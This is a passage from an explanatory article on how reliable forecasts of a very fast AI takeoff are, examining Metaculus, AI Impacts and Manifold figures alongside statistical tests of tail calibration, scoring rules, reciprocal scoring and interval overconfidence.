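# How reliable are crowd forecasts of extreme outcomes such as a very fast AI takeoff?

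## What a fast-takeoff probability is and who has published one

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff means the period from AI that roughly matches human ability to AI far beyond it. A slow takeoff could last decades, while a very fast one would last between a few days and about six months, though writers draw the line in different places. No takeoff has yet finished, so nobody can use past cases to work out how often they are fast. Forecasting websites, survey teams and prediction markets still publish probabilities for a very fast takeoff, and anyone who wants to use them has to know what question the forecasters were answering.

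The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is a feedback loop. AI systems do some of the work of AI research, which produces better AI systems, which then do more of the work. If this feedback is strong enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, which *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical treatment, describes as years of advances arriving within months. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technical work into years or months. Many AI researchers reject the idea, but it is no longer a fringe view. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the co-authors of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

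### How people measure the speed

The most direct measure of takeoff speed is the number of months between the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability, and the arrival of superintelligence, a system far beyond it. Forecasting sites mostly use this measure, and they mostly start the clock at "weak" AGI, which does not have to act in the physical world. The result depends on how both terms are defined. A lower bar for AGI makes the measured takeoff longer, even if AI progress is the same.

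Other forecasters consider how many times faster AI research becomes. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to put such a question to 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The question was how likely the rate of AI progress is to more than triple if AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. This threshold is fairly low, because a tripling fits three years of progress into one, which is much slower than a takeoff that lasts weeks.

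Economists would measure takeoff speed by how long world output takes to double. At 3% growth a year, that is about 23 years. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed in 2018 to call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year stretch before it first doubles within a single year. Statistical offices already collect the data for this measure, but it lags. A laboratory could build a superintelligent system months before the output figures showed any effect, so a takeoff of a few weeks might be over before it appeared in the data.

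### Distributions, quantiles and tails

In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* described this forecast a month before that date, which has since passed without the population becoming infinite.

A probability distribution expresses uncertainty, which a single-date forecast does not, by spreading 100% over every possible outcome, here every possible length of a takeoff. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies. For example, 5% lies below the 5th percentile, 25% below the lower quartile, 50% below the median and 75% below the upper quartile. Tail probability, or tail mass, is the share beyond some extreme value, such as the probability of a takeoff shorter than one month.

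Metaculus is a website that pools forecasts from members of the public. One of its users, casens (2021), asked for a probability distribution over the number of months between a weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI (question 9062, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*). By July 2025, 320 people had answered. Their pooled forecast had a median of 29.9 months, with a quarter of the probability below 8.2 months and a quarter above 120 months (ten years). It put 1.2% below 0.033 months (one day) and 12.1% above 600 months (fifty years).

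Six months falls between those figures, so estimating the share below it takes a curve. A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve drawn over the logarithm of the months, is a reasonable choice, because the quartiles sit at nearly equal ratios from the median: 29.9 is 3.7 times 8.2, and 120 is 4.0 times 29.9. Under a lognormal with median m and quartiles q₁ and q₃, the probability of a takeoff shorter than t months is

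P(T < t) = Φ((ln t − ln m) / σ), with σ = ln(q₃ / q₁) / 1.349,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The July figures give a σ of about 1.99, and for t = 6 the formula gives roughly 21%.

For t = 0.033, or one day, the formula gives about 0.03%. The crowd gave 1.2% to a takeoff of under a day, nearly forty times as much. The mismatch is smaller at the slow end, where the formula gives 6.6% beyond fifty years and the crowd gave 12.1%. The 1.2% therefore did not come from smoothly extending the middle of the crowd's distribution. It could have come from a few people with strong convictions, or from the way the site records answers.

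### Two meanings of "extreme"

An outcome can be extreme because it lies at the far end of a scale or because people think it unlikely. A takeoff of under six months is near the far end of a scale that runs to fifty years, but the Metaculus crowd gave it a 21% chance. A takeoff of under a day, at 1.2%, is extreme in both senses. People who take "extreme" to mean "negligible" will dismiss the six-month outcome as well as the one-day outcome.

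Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an economic model to study an acceleration in AI progress that sustains itself while computing hardware and human labour stay fixed. This requires AI both to take over a growing share of research tasks and to get more research done per unit of computing on the tasks it already performs. Neither kind of progress can make up for a shortage of the other. On recent data, the share of tasks looks to be growing fast enough, but the efficiency gains are borderline, and the self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of simulated runs.

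Tadepalli's condition for an explosion is that the acceleration keeps going without more hardware or people. It sets no deadline for reaching superintelligence, so an explosion could take years, and the 49% is not a probability of a very fast takeoff.

### Who the forecasters are

Metaculus forecasters are self-selected. By late October 2025, question 9062 had 332 forecasters, about a fifth as many as the roughly 1,700 who had forecast when the first weak AGI would arrive. An older question with almost the same title, number 4123 (Barnett, 2020, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*), asks about the gap before a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions and does not have to act. In both questions, the period starts when weak AGI is created, which Metaculus defines with a list of criteria. According to the text reproduced in Andy Matuschak's notes, a weak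 AGI must be a single unified piece of software, so a bundle of specialised programs would not count.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who publish AI research. In October 2023, for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it wrote to researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals. It reached 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the overall rate. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports checks for participation bias. The respondents know the technology, but they were not selected for forecasting skill.

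The survey asked about events after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each participant who received the intelligence-explosion item saw one of three versions:

- The chance, within two years of HLMI and within thirty, of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions".
- The chance, over the same two windows, that the rate of global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)".
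- The chance that a particular argument is broadly correct. The argument holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could, in less than five years, make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster".

An earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asked experts when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and how fast they expected progress to be. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 AI Impacts round, which had 352 respondents. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest AI Impacts round, from 2024. The figures in the table below come from the 2016 and 2023 rounds.

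On Manifold, a prediction market, people buy and sell shares in outcomes, usually with play money, and the price serves as the probability. One of its markets pays out if "six months or fewer elapse" between AGI and superintelligence, as judged by the site's users. The six months are counted from when yes votes outnumber no votes in a monthly poll on whether weak AGI exists, and a nearly identical poll determines when superintelligence has arrived. The first poll doesn't define weak AGI, except to say that the system need not manipulate the physical world. When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought weak AGI existed. A trader could therefore win this bet because opinion changed quickly, even if no AI system had changed.

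Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* sets a stricter test, in which superintelligence must follow AGI within six months and cause significant and disruptive change in the world within those same six months. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public has assigned probabilities to a "rapid progress" scenario.

### The published numbers

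| Source | Date | Forecasters | Wording | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| casens, Metaculus 9062 | November 2024 | 283 | After weak AGI, "how many months will it be before the first superintelligent AI is created?" | 2.1% under one day; quartiles 12.1, 42.2 and 141.6 months; 10.7% over 600 months |
| casens, Metaculus 9062 | July 2025 | 320 | Same | 1.2% under one day; quartiles 8.2, 29.9 and 120 months; 12.1% over 600 months |
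| casens, Metaculus 9062 | Late October 2025 | 332 | Same | Quartiles 9.5, 32.8 and 135 months |
| Barnett, Metaculus 4123 | December 2024 | 231 | After weak AGI, "how many months will it be before the first superintelligent oracle?" | 3.9% under one day; quartiles 4.5, 19.7 and 119.1 months; 16.1% over 360 months |
| Barnett, Metaculus 4123 | February 2025 | 233 | Same | 3.1% under one day; quartiles 5.0, 19.1 and 97.8 months; 14.6% over 360 months |
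| Barnett, Metaculus 4123 | Late October 2025 | 240 | Same | Quartiles 5.0, 22.4 and 159 months |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 282 | After HLMI, "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions" | Median 10% within two years, 60% within thirty |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 298 | After HLMI, technological improvement will "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" | Median 20% within two years, 80% within thirty |
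| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 299 | How likely the feedback argument is to be "broadly correct" | 29% of respondents chose a band above 60% |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2016 | 352 in the whole survey | The tenfold-increase and feedback-argument questions | Median 20% within two years, 80% within thirty; 29% chose a band above 60% |
| Manifold | February 2026 | Play-money traders | "AGI to ASI + transformative change in a span of 6 months" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) | 20% before 2030; 84% after 2030 or never |

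Between November 2024 and July 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the length of the takeoff fell from 42 months to 30, and the lognormal estimate of the probability of a takeoff in under six months rose from about 14% to 21%. The probability of a takeoff within a day fell from 2.1% to 1.2%, although it ought to have risen if it measured the same belief as the rest of the distribution. By October the median had risen back to about 33 months.

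The probability of a very fast takeoff can be read from question 4123 without curve-fitting. The lower quartile was about five months in both 2025 readings, so the crowd gave more than a 25% probability to a very fast takeoff to a superintelligent oracle. A superintelligent AI could presumably answer questions as well as act, so one would expect shorter delays throughout the oracle forecast than in the forecast for question 9062. The oracle median is indeed shorter, but in October 2025 the upper quartile was 159 months, against 135 for question 9062, even though the oracle should be the easier milestone. Different people answered the two questions, and their forecasts were not required to be consistent.

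Another comparison within Metaculus shows a larger gap. In October 2025 the median date for weak AGI was 27 September 2027. Adding the 32.6 months then forecast on casens' question puts superintelligence around June 2030. But some 1,800 Metaculus forecasters put the first "general AI system", under a separate set of criteria, at June 2033, three years after that. Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and the definitions may account for part of the difference, but the takeoff figure and the arrival dates do not form one consistent view of the future.

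Metaculus users gave a much higher probability of a fast takeoff than AI researchers did. Two years falls between the lower quartile and median of the Metaculus forecast, which implies a probability between 25% and 50% that superintelligence arrives within two years of weak AGI. The median researcher in 2023 gave 10% for the two years after HLMI. This gap is surprising because HLMI is a more demanding milestone than weak AGI, so the remaining time to superintelligence should be shorter. Some of the gap may come from the researchers' endpoint, "vastly better than humans at all professions", which is a demanding standard. Some may come from the considerable progress in AI during the two years between the forecasts. Differences between the two groups of respondents probably matter as well, and these figures cannot separate the three explanations.

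AI Impacts' survey respondents gave nearly the same answers about an intelligence explosion in 2016 and 2023. In both years, the medians for a tenfold speed-up were 20% and 80%, and 29% of respondents rated the feedback argument more than 60% likely. Their timelines changed much more. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, the date by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers may have settled views about what follows human-level AI, but the medians could also be stable because people choose round numbers such as 20% and 80% when they have no better estimate. A median at a popular round number can stay the same while many individual answers change.

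The 20% on Manifold is close to the Metaculus estimate of 21% only by coincidence, because the two questions differ. Metaculus forecasters assume weak AGI has arrived and predict the time from then to superintelligence. Manifold traders had to estimate the probability that AGI arrives before 2030, superintelligence follows within six months, and serious disruption results. If AGI before 2030 is uncertain, the 20% implies a chance above 20% of a fast takeoff once AGI exists.

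The smaller prices in the same market give reason to be cautious about small probabilities in general. In February 2026, traders still had a fast takeoff "Before 2025" at 1.3% and "Before 2026" at 1.2%, although both dates had passed. The prices were also inconsistent, because anything that happened before 2025 also happened before 2026, so the earlier window cannot be more likely. Prices of about 1% seem to remain when nobody bothers to trade an option down to zero, and the Metaculus figure for a takeoff within a day is also about 1%. Manifold says its forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the truth on average, which is too coarse a measure for judging a probability of 1%.

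All the Metaculus readings also predate the events of 2026, including the publication of *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

No outcome has yet tested any of the takeoff forecasts. Metaculus has scheduled question 9062 to resolve on 1 January 2200 and question 4123 on 1 January 2300. Those dates are outer limits, and a fast takeoff would settle the questions much sooner. A forecast of a gap longer than fifty years could be confirmed only fifty years after weak AGI arrives.

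## What it would take to show that a tail probability is reliable

### What a probability for a one-off event can mean

We can check a weather service's 30% forecasts by counting how often it rained on the days that got them, but a takeoff will happen at most once. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on forecasting heavy rain, notes that one outcome cannot show a forecast to be right or wrong unless the forecast was 0% or 100%. Neither a three-month takeoff nor a ten-year one would show whether Metaculus forecasts in July 2025 were right to imply a roughly 21% chance of a takeoff lasting under six months.

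One way to test probabilities is to treat them as betting prices. Someone who believes there is a 21% chance that the takeoff will last less than six months should be willing to buy or sell, for 21 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. A set of such prices is coherent if no opponent can combine bets into a guaranteed profit. The Manifold prices for a fast takeoff before 2025 and before 2026 fail this test, because an opponent could sell the earlier ticket, buy the later one and make at least a tenth of a cent whatever happened. Anyone can run this test without waiting for a takeoff, but it is weak, because even someone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive an hour after AGI can pass it.

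A forecaster is calibrated if about 2% of the events to which they gave a 2% chance happen. To apply this test to a single forecast, somebody has to choose a group of similar forecasts to put it in. The takeoff forecast could belong with all Metaculus questions about AI, with its long-range questions on any subject, or with every forecast near 2%. A crowd may be calibrated in one of these groups and badly off in another. A forecaster who knows very little can also be calibrated, by giving every question in a group the group's average rate. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that judging forecasts by calibration can penalise useful ones.

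Another test is whether the probability stays the same when the question is reworded. A person who gives a 10% chance to a takeoff of under six months should also give six months as the 10th percentile of its length. Small probabilities tend to do badly on this test. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that people give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it, and otherwise underweight or ignore it. They also warn that people can give a group of outcomes a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its members. If an answer changes with the wording, the forecaster may not have had a settled belief, though a consistent answer could still be wrong.

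Sceptics think none of this shows that tail probabilities are reliable. In the best-known criticism, the risk writer Nassim Taleb and co-authors called the research on superforecasters a "masquerade" in 2022. They argue that tournament scores on ordinary questions are no evidence of accuracy on rare, enormous events. For those events they recommend extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest values on record. A takeoff is even harder to forecast, because it has no past values to extrapolate from and no obvious reference class, and the question will resolve only once.

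In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defend the superforecasting research but acknowledge its limits. The tournaments that identified superforecasters used questions whose answers experts had judged, in advance, to be between 10% and 90% likely. They expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows where it runs out. But they argue that refusing to estimate probabilities does not get rid of them. Society cannot afford to prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, and if nobody may call a worst-case story improbable, anyone with such a story can veto a technology, as some would have vetoed the Large Hadron Collider. This is a good argument that decision-makers need tail probabilities, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate them well. There is far less evidence that superforecasters' 0.1% estimates are reliable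 than that their 30% estimates are.

### Calibration for a whole distribution, and for its tail

A takeoff forecast is a distribution over lengths, so the test has to cover more than one probability. The usual tool is the probability integral transform. For each resolved question, take the forecast's cumulative distribution function F, which gives the probability of an outcome at or below any value, and evaluate it at the outcome y that occurred:

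z = F(y).

If the crowd's median was 30 months and the takeoff lasted 30 months, z is 0.5. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's z values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a histogram of them is flat. If the values cluster near 0 and 1, the forecaster's ranges were too narrow.

A flat histogram is little evidence that extreme tail probabilities are reliable. With ten bars, the lowest bar collects every outcome below the 10th percentile. On the lognormal curve fitted to the July 2025 Metaculus forecast, that bar covers every takeoff shorter than about two months, so takeoffs of one day and seven weeks are counted together.

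Errors in the tail can also cancel out in the histogram of z values. Here is a numerical version of an example from *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025). Suppose an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Each time, a forecaster tosses a coin and announces either an even spread from −100 to 100 or an even spread from 0 to 200. Both forecasts are wrong, but the z values from the first fill the upper half of the histogram and those from the second fill the lower half, so the histogram is flat. Outcomes above 90 happen 10% of the time, but the forecaster gives them a probability of either 5% or 55%. The average is 30%, three times the true rate. For outcomes above 99, the average forecast is about 25 times the true rate.

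Allen and colleagues therefore define tail calibration separately. Choose a high threshold t. Outcomes must pass t as often as the forecasts said they would, which one checks with the occurrence ratio:

(number of outcomes above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t).

A ratio above 1 means that forecasters gave extremes too little probability. The sizes of the extremes must be right as well. For the outcomes that did pass t, the quantity

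(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

must spread evenly between 0 and 1. Tail calibration requires both to hold as t moves further and further out. The definition is for unusually large values, so for fast takeoffs one would apply it to speed instead of length. If forecasters gave 20% to a takeoff of under six months and 10% to one of under two months, then in a large set of such forecasts a fifth of the outcomes should come in under six months, and half of those under two.

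A forecast can meet either condition without the other. If a forecaster doubles the true probability of every outcome beyond t, the forecast still gets the relative likelihood of those outcomes right, but it predicts them twice as often as they occur.

Weather forecasting has enough data to run the test. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) checked a year of temperature forecasts for land across the globe. In three-day forecasts from the standard physics-based system of ECMWF, the European weather centre, heat above the local 90th percentile occurred 1.14 times as often as forecast. For record-breaking heat the ratio was 1.48, so the error grew towards the extremes. A standard statistical correction improved the system's average scores but made it forecast extreme heat too often, with ratios falling from 0.89 at the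 90th percentile to 0.72 for records. Two AI weather models stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 for records. The average scores alone would not have shown these differences.

More scoring would not solve the problem either. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong kind of tail, and Allen and colleagues extended the result to several rules used together. The rules fail because a change far enough out in a distribution's tail has almost no effect on the expected score.

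Judging forecasters only on the extremes that happened favours those who always predict extremes. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose there are 100 possible disasters, each with a true probability of 10%, and ten occur. An alarmist said 90% every time and a careful forecaster said 10%. On the ten that occurred, the alarmist's average squared error is 0.01 and the careful forecaster's is 0.81. On all 100, the alarmist's is 0.73 and the careful forecaster's is 0.09. Wessel and colleagues found a version of this in their own field, where some studies had praised a single high-resolution simulation for its small errors on record-breaking days. That simulation ran hotter than the ensemble average in over 80% of those cases, so selecting record days favoured it. If an AI takeoff turns out to be very fast, the people who always said it would be will look like the best forecasters,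 but that alone will be poor evidence that they were.

### How many resolved questions it takes

Suppose a crowd says 2% and the truth might be 4%. To tell the two apart, one counts how many of n similar, independent events occur. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of rejecting the 2% when it is true, and an 80% chance of rejecting it when the truth is 4%), the number of questions needed is approximately

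n = ((1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²,

with p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.04. This comes to about 480. In 500 questions, a true 2% produces ten events on average and a true 4% produces twenty. A count of 17 or more would turn up less than 3% of the time under the lower rate and about four times in five under the higher one.

The requirement grows quickly towards the tail. Telling 20% from 40% takes about 36 questions. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 9,900.

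Larger disagreements take fewer resolved questions to settle. For the one-day takeoff, the Metaculus crowd's probability was 1.2% and the lognormal curve's was 0.03%. Among 135 comparable questions, a true rate of 1.2% would produce at least one event 80% of the time, compared with 4% of the time for a true rate of 0.03%. A few hundred resolved questions could therefore show that a tail is grossly inflated, but not that it is off by a factor of two.

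The calculation assumes independent questions, but one surprise about how fast AI improves moves many AI questions at once. The AI outcomes that have already fallen in the tails of forecasters' distributions are not independent either. If every pair of questions has a correlation of only 0.01, 500 questions carry as much information about the average rate as 83 independent ones.

The takeoff itself will give us only one outcome to check forecasts against. If one forecaster gave a very fast takeoff a 20% chance and another gave it 2%, its happening would favour the first forecaster by ten to one. Its not happening would favour the second by 0.98 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to one, which would hardly change anybody's mind. For the one-day takeoff, where the forecasts are 1.2% and 0.03%, a non-event would favour the lower figure by only about 1.01 to one.

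### Why forecasters have little reason to work on the tail

Two proper scoring rules are in common use. The Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, define a strictly proper rule as one whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probability p. How much a forecaster loses by missing p is another matter. For the Brier score the expected loss is (f − p)², and for the log score it is

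p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

If the true probability is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, the expected loss is 0.00008 in Brier score and about 0.007 in log score. If the true probability is 50% and the forecaster says 40%, the expected loss is 0.01 in Brier score, over a hundred times as much, and 0.02 in log score. Suppose a sponsor pays $100 per point. Under the Brier score, a day of research that corrects the tenfold error earns the forecaster less than a cent on average, while a day spent correcting the 40% forecast could earn a dollar. Under the log score, the tail research earns 67 cents, still too little to pay for a day's work.

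The log score also penalizes forecasters more for guessing too low than for guessing too high. Saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% adds 0.014 to the expected penalty, twice as much as saying 1% when the truth is 0.1%, and the penalty is infinite for saying 0% to something that then happens. Karger and colleagues recommend log-based rules for extreme risks on these grounds. The choice of rule also affects who counts as a good forecaster. When Merkle and Steyvers ranked ten people on the same 21 questions about world events, the Brier and log rankings had a correlation of only 0.15. The person who came third under the Brier score came last under the log score, because some of their extreme forecasts had been wrong. Ten people is a small group, but the result suggests that trust in the tail forecasts of "the best" forecasters should depend on how they were chosen.

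Delay shrinks the incentive further. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $100 paid in 2200, the outer limit for Metaculus question 9062, is worth about 60 cents now, and no current forecaster will be alive to collect it.

Uncertainty about whether a forecast will be scored can bias the forecast as well as affect the effort put into it. A proper scoring rule still rewards honest forecasts when the chance of being scored is small, provided that chance is the same whatever happens. On question 9062 the chance differs, because a fast takeoff would settle the question early and a slow one might leave it open for decades. Suppose a forecaster thinks a fast takeoff has a 10% chance, and their forecast is certain to be scored if it happens but has only a 50% chance of being scored if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, their best report is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50), or about 18%.

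Forecasters can also have the opposite incentive, to understate the probability of an extreme outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks an employee for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt, with payment at the end of the quarter. The employee does best by answering zero, because a bankrupt firm pays nobody. Lehmann applies the same reasoning to global catastrophes. Someone who expects a very fast takeoff to end in disaster has no reason to care about their score if one happens, and so has a reason to understate its probability. How these two incentives balance out among Metaculus users is unknown.

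### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring is an attempt to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed splitting forecasters with strong track records into separate teams and rewarding each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. The score is available within days, even for a question that resolves in 2200. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its median is to work out the true answer.

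It can also be stable for everyone to give the same lazy answer, because anyone who expects the others to give it is rewarded for giving it too. Karger and colleagues show that, in a simple model, this problem disappears if everyone knows that at least one participant will always put in the effort and everyone believes that effort leads to the same answer. Friends on opposite teams could also collude, which organisers can try to prevent by keeping team membership anonymous.

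The main test was an experiment in June 2021. The researchers asked 1,284 online participants for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of ten quantities that would be known by the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They offered one group $100 for being the most accurate by Brier score, and a second group the same prize for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a random draw. On the medians, the superforecaster-matching group did about as well as the Brier group (−0.52 against −0.53 on a standardised error scale, where lower is better, p = 0.40), and both beat the control group (−0.34). On all five percentiles together, the superforecaster-matching group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03).

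The five-percentile result uses a measure that is unsuitable for judging tails. The researchers added up the squared distances between each percentile and the actual outcome. A forecaster does best on that measure by giving the same number for all five percentiles, so a narrow forecast beats an honest wide one. The experiment is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people to find a good central estimate over a few weeks, but very weak evidence about whether their 5th percentiles were in the right place.

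Lehmann also objects that the method is meant for two comparable teams predicting each other, whereas these participants predicted a panel that they had every reason to think knew better than they did. After reviewing over 25 such methods, Lehmann calls the evidence for them "sparse and weak", mostly because participants find the methods hard to understand. The review does include one result on rare events, from Atanasov and co-authors (2025), who found that scoring people against a combination of other people's answers improved their judgments of low-probability events compared with no incentive, by about as much as the Brier score did. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used peer-based scores to estimate who the better forecasters were, without looking at outcomes. Weighting forecasters in this way improved the combined forecast across 14 datasets.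 Agreement with one's peers therefore seems to carry information about accuracy, at least on questions that people could later check.

Reciprocal scoring's most important weakness for forecasting a fast takeoff is that it discourages people from using private knowledge. Lehmann gives the example of people who earn a reward for labelling a picture in the same way as a stranger. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx will write "lynx", since the stranger probably won't know the difference. Likewise, a researcher with unusual and good reasons to expect a takeoff within weeks would score best by giving the conventional answer. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams reduce the problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of knowing the same thing, the chance that none of them does is 0.5%. But the 10% and the independence are both assumptions, and neither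 is safe in a small field where a few laboratories hold the most relevant evidence.

Two teams can converge on a wrong forecast because they share a misconception, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. Teams also don't always converge. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament that used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. Specialists and superforecasters spent four months trying to persuade each other, with little effect on either side. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing expert panel has tried a related method, a question about the panel's own future votes.

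### Forecasts that have had decades to resolve

A few long-range forecasts are old enough to check. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged how likely various national borders were to change. After the last deadline passed in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

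Forecasts became less accurate at longer time horizons, but accuracy didn't collapse. On nuclear weapons, specialists were more accurate than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057, and they also beat a formula that was given in advance how often such events would occur. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with the time horizon about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons. Averaging everybody's forecasts helped most at 25 years. These results are evidence that long-range forecasting is possible in some areas, though they rest on only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

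Tetlock and colleagues' result does not show that forecasts of tail probabilities are reliable. They chose subjects that change slowly but not too rarely, and over 25 years about 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions resolved as yes. Forecasters could only answer in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round down to zero if that was closer. As a result, 65% of answers were zero, and a person who thought 4% gave the same answer as one who thought 0.001%. Tetlock and colleagues themselves attribute the forecasters' success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

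The 1997 group answered one question about a more extreme event, the use of nuclear weapons in combat. Specialists put the probability at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others put it at 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so specialists got the better scores. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores for an imaginary history with a nuclear war before 2007, and specialists scored worse, with an average log score of 3.21 against 2.63 for the others. Even the real result is weak evidence about the true risk. If the risk had been 5% every year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear war.

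Checking whether a person's forecasts of a takeoff within one month, six months and two years fit together might help to identify the better forecasters before the takeoff questions resolve. If the risk of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the risk over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, so a 1% annual risk of nuclear war becomes 63% over a century. Most forecasters raised their probabilities too slowly as the horizon lengthened. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate. This evidence is one correlation in a small sample, and Tetlock and colleagues worry that people who do well in calm periods may be the most exposed when change is abrupt.

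The Forecasting Research Institute has a larger test under way. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes plans to check, as the institute's 2030 questions resolve, whether people who were accurate over one or two years are also accurate over five to eight, and whether the accurate ones hold different views about long-run risks. Until then, a good short-run record is weak evidence that anyone's takeoff forecast is reliable.

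## Interval overconfidence and what it does to the tails

Nobody can check a takeoff forecast yet, but psychologists have spent more than fifty years asking people to give ranges for quantities with known values. The true values fall outside the ranges far too often. A range that is too narrow leaves too little probability outside it, so the same overconfidence could make a forecaster's probability of a very fast takeoff too low, possibly by a factor of ten or more.

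### What overprecision is

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, define overprecision as excessive certainty about the accuracy of one's beliefs. They distinguish it from overestimating one's own ability and from thinking oneself better than others. A forecaster can therefore think poorly of their own record and still give ranges that are too narrow.

A biased median is a different problem from intervals that are too narrow. Suppose someone gives 90% intervals for the dates of 100 AI milestones. If they are calibrated, about five milestones will arrive before their intervals begin and about five after their intervals end. If 30 arrive before their intervals and none after, the medians are too late, and moving every forecast earlier would fix most of the problem. If 25 arrive before and 25 after, the medians are fine but the intervals are too narrow.

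### How often the answer falls outside the range

The best-known experiment is in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (2013, first circulated as a draft in 1969). They asked students in Harvard Business School courses, all of whom knew some decision analysis, for the quartiles and two extreme points of their distribution for each of ten quantities. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the results in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976). One group gave 1st and 99th percentiles, and the true value fell outside them 46% of the time instead of the expected 2%. Another group gave 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles, and the true value fell outside those 40% of the time instead of the expected 0.2%.

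Students asked for limits that should have missed the true value a tenth as often gave limits that missed it almost as often. Asking for the "minimum" and "maximum" possible values did not help either, as 47% of true values fell outside that range. These results are worrying for anyone who reads a forecaster's 0.1% as a tenth of their 1%.

Alpert and Raiffa then showed new groups their results on ten questions, urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", and asked ten more. The share of true answers that fell outside participants' 1st-to-99th percentile ranges dropped from 39% to 23%, still more than ten times the 2% target.

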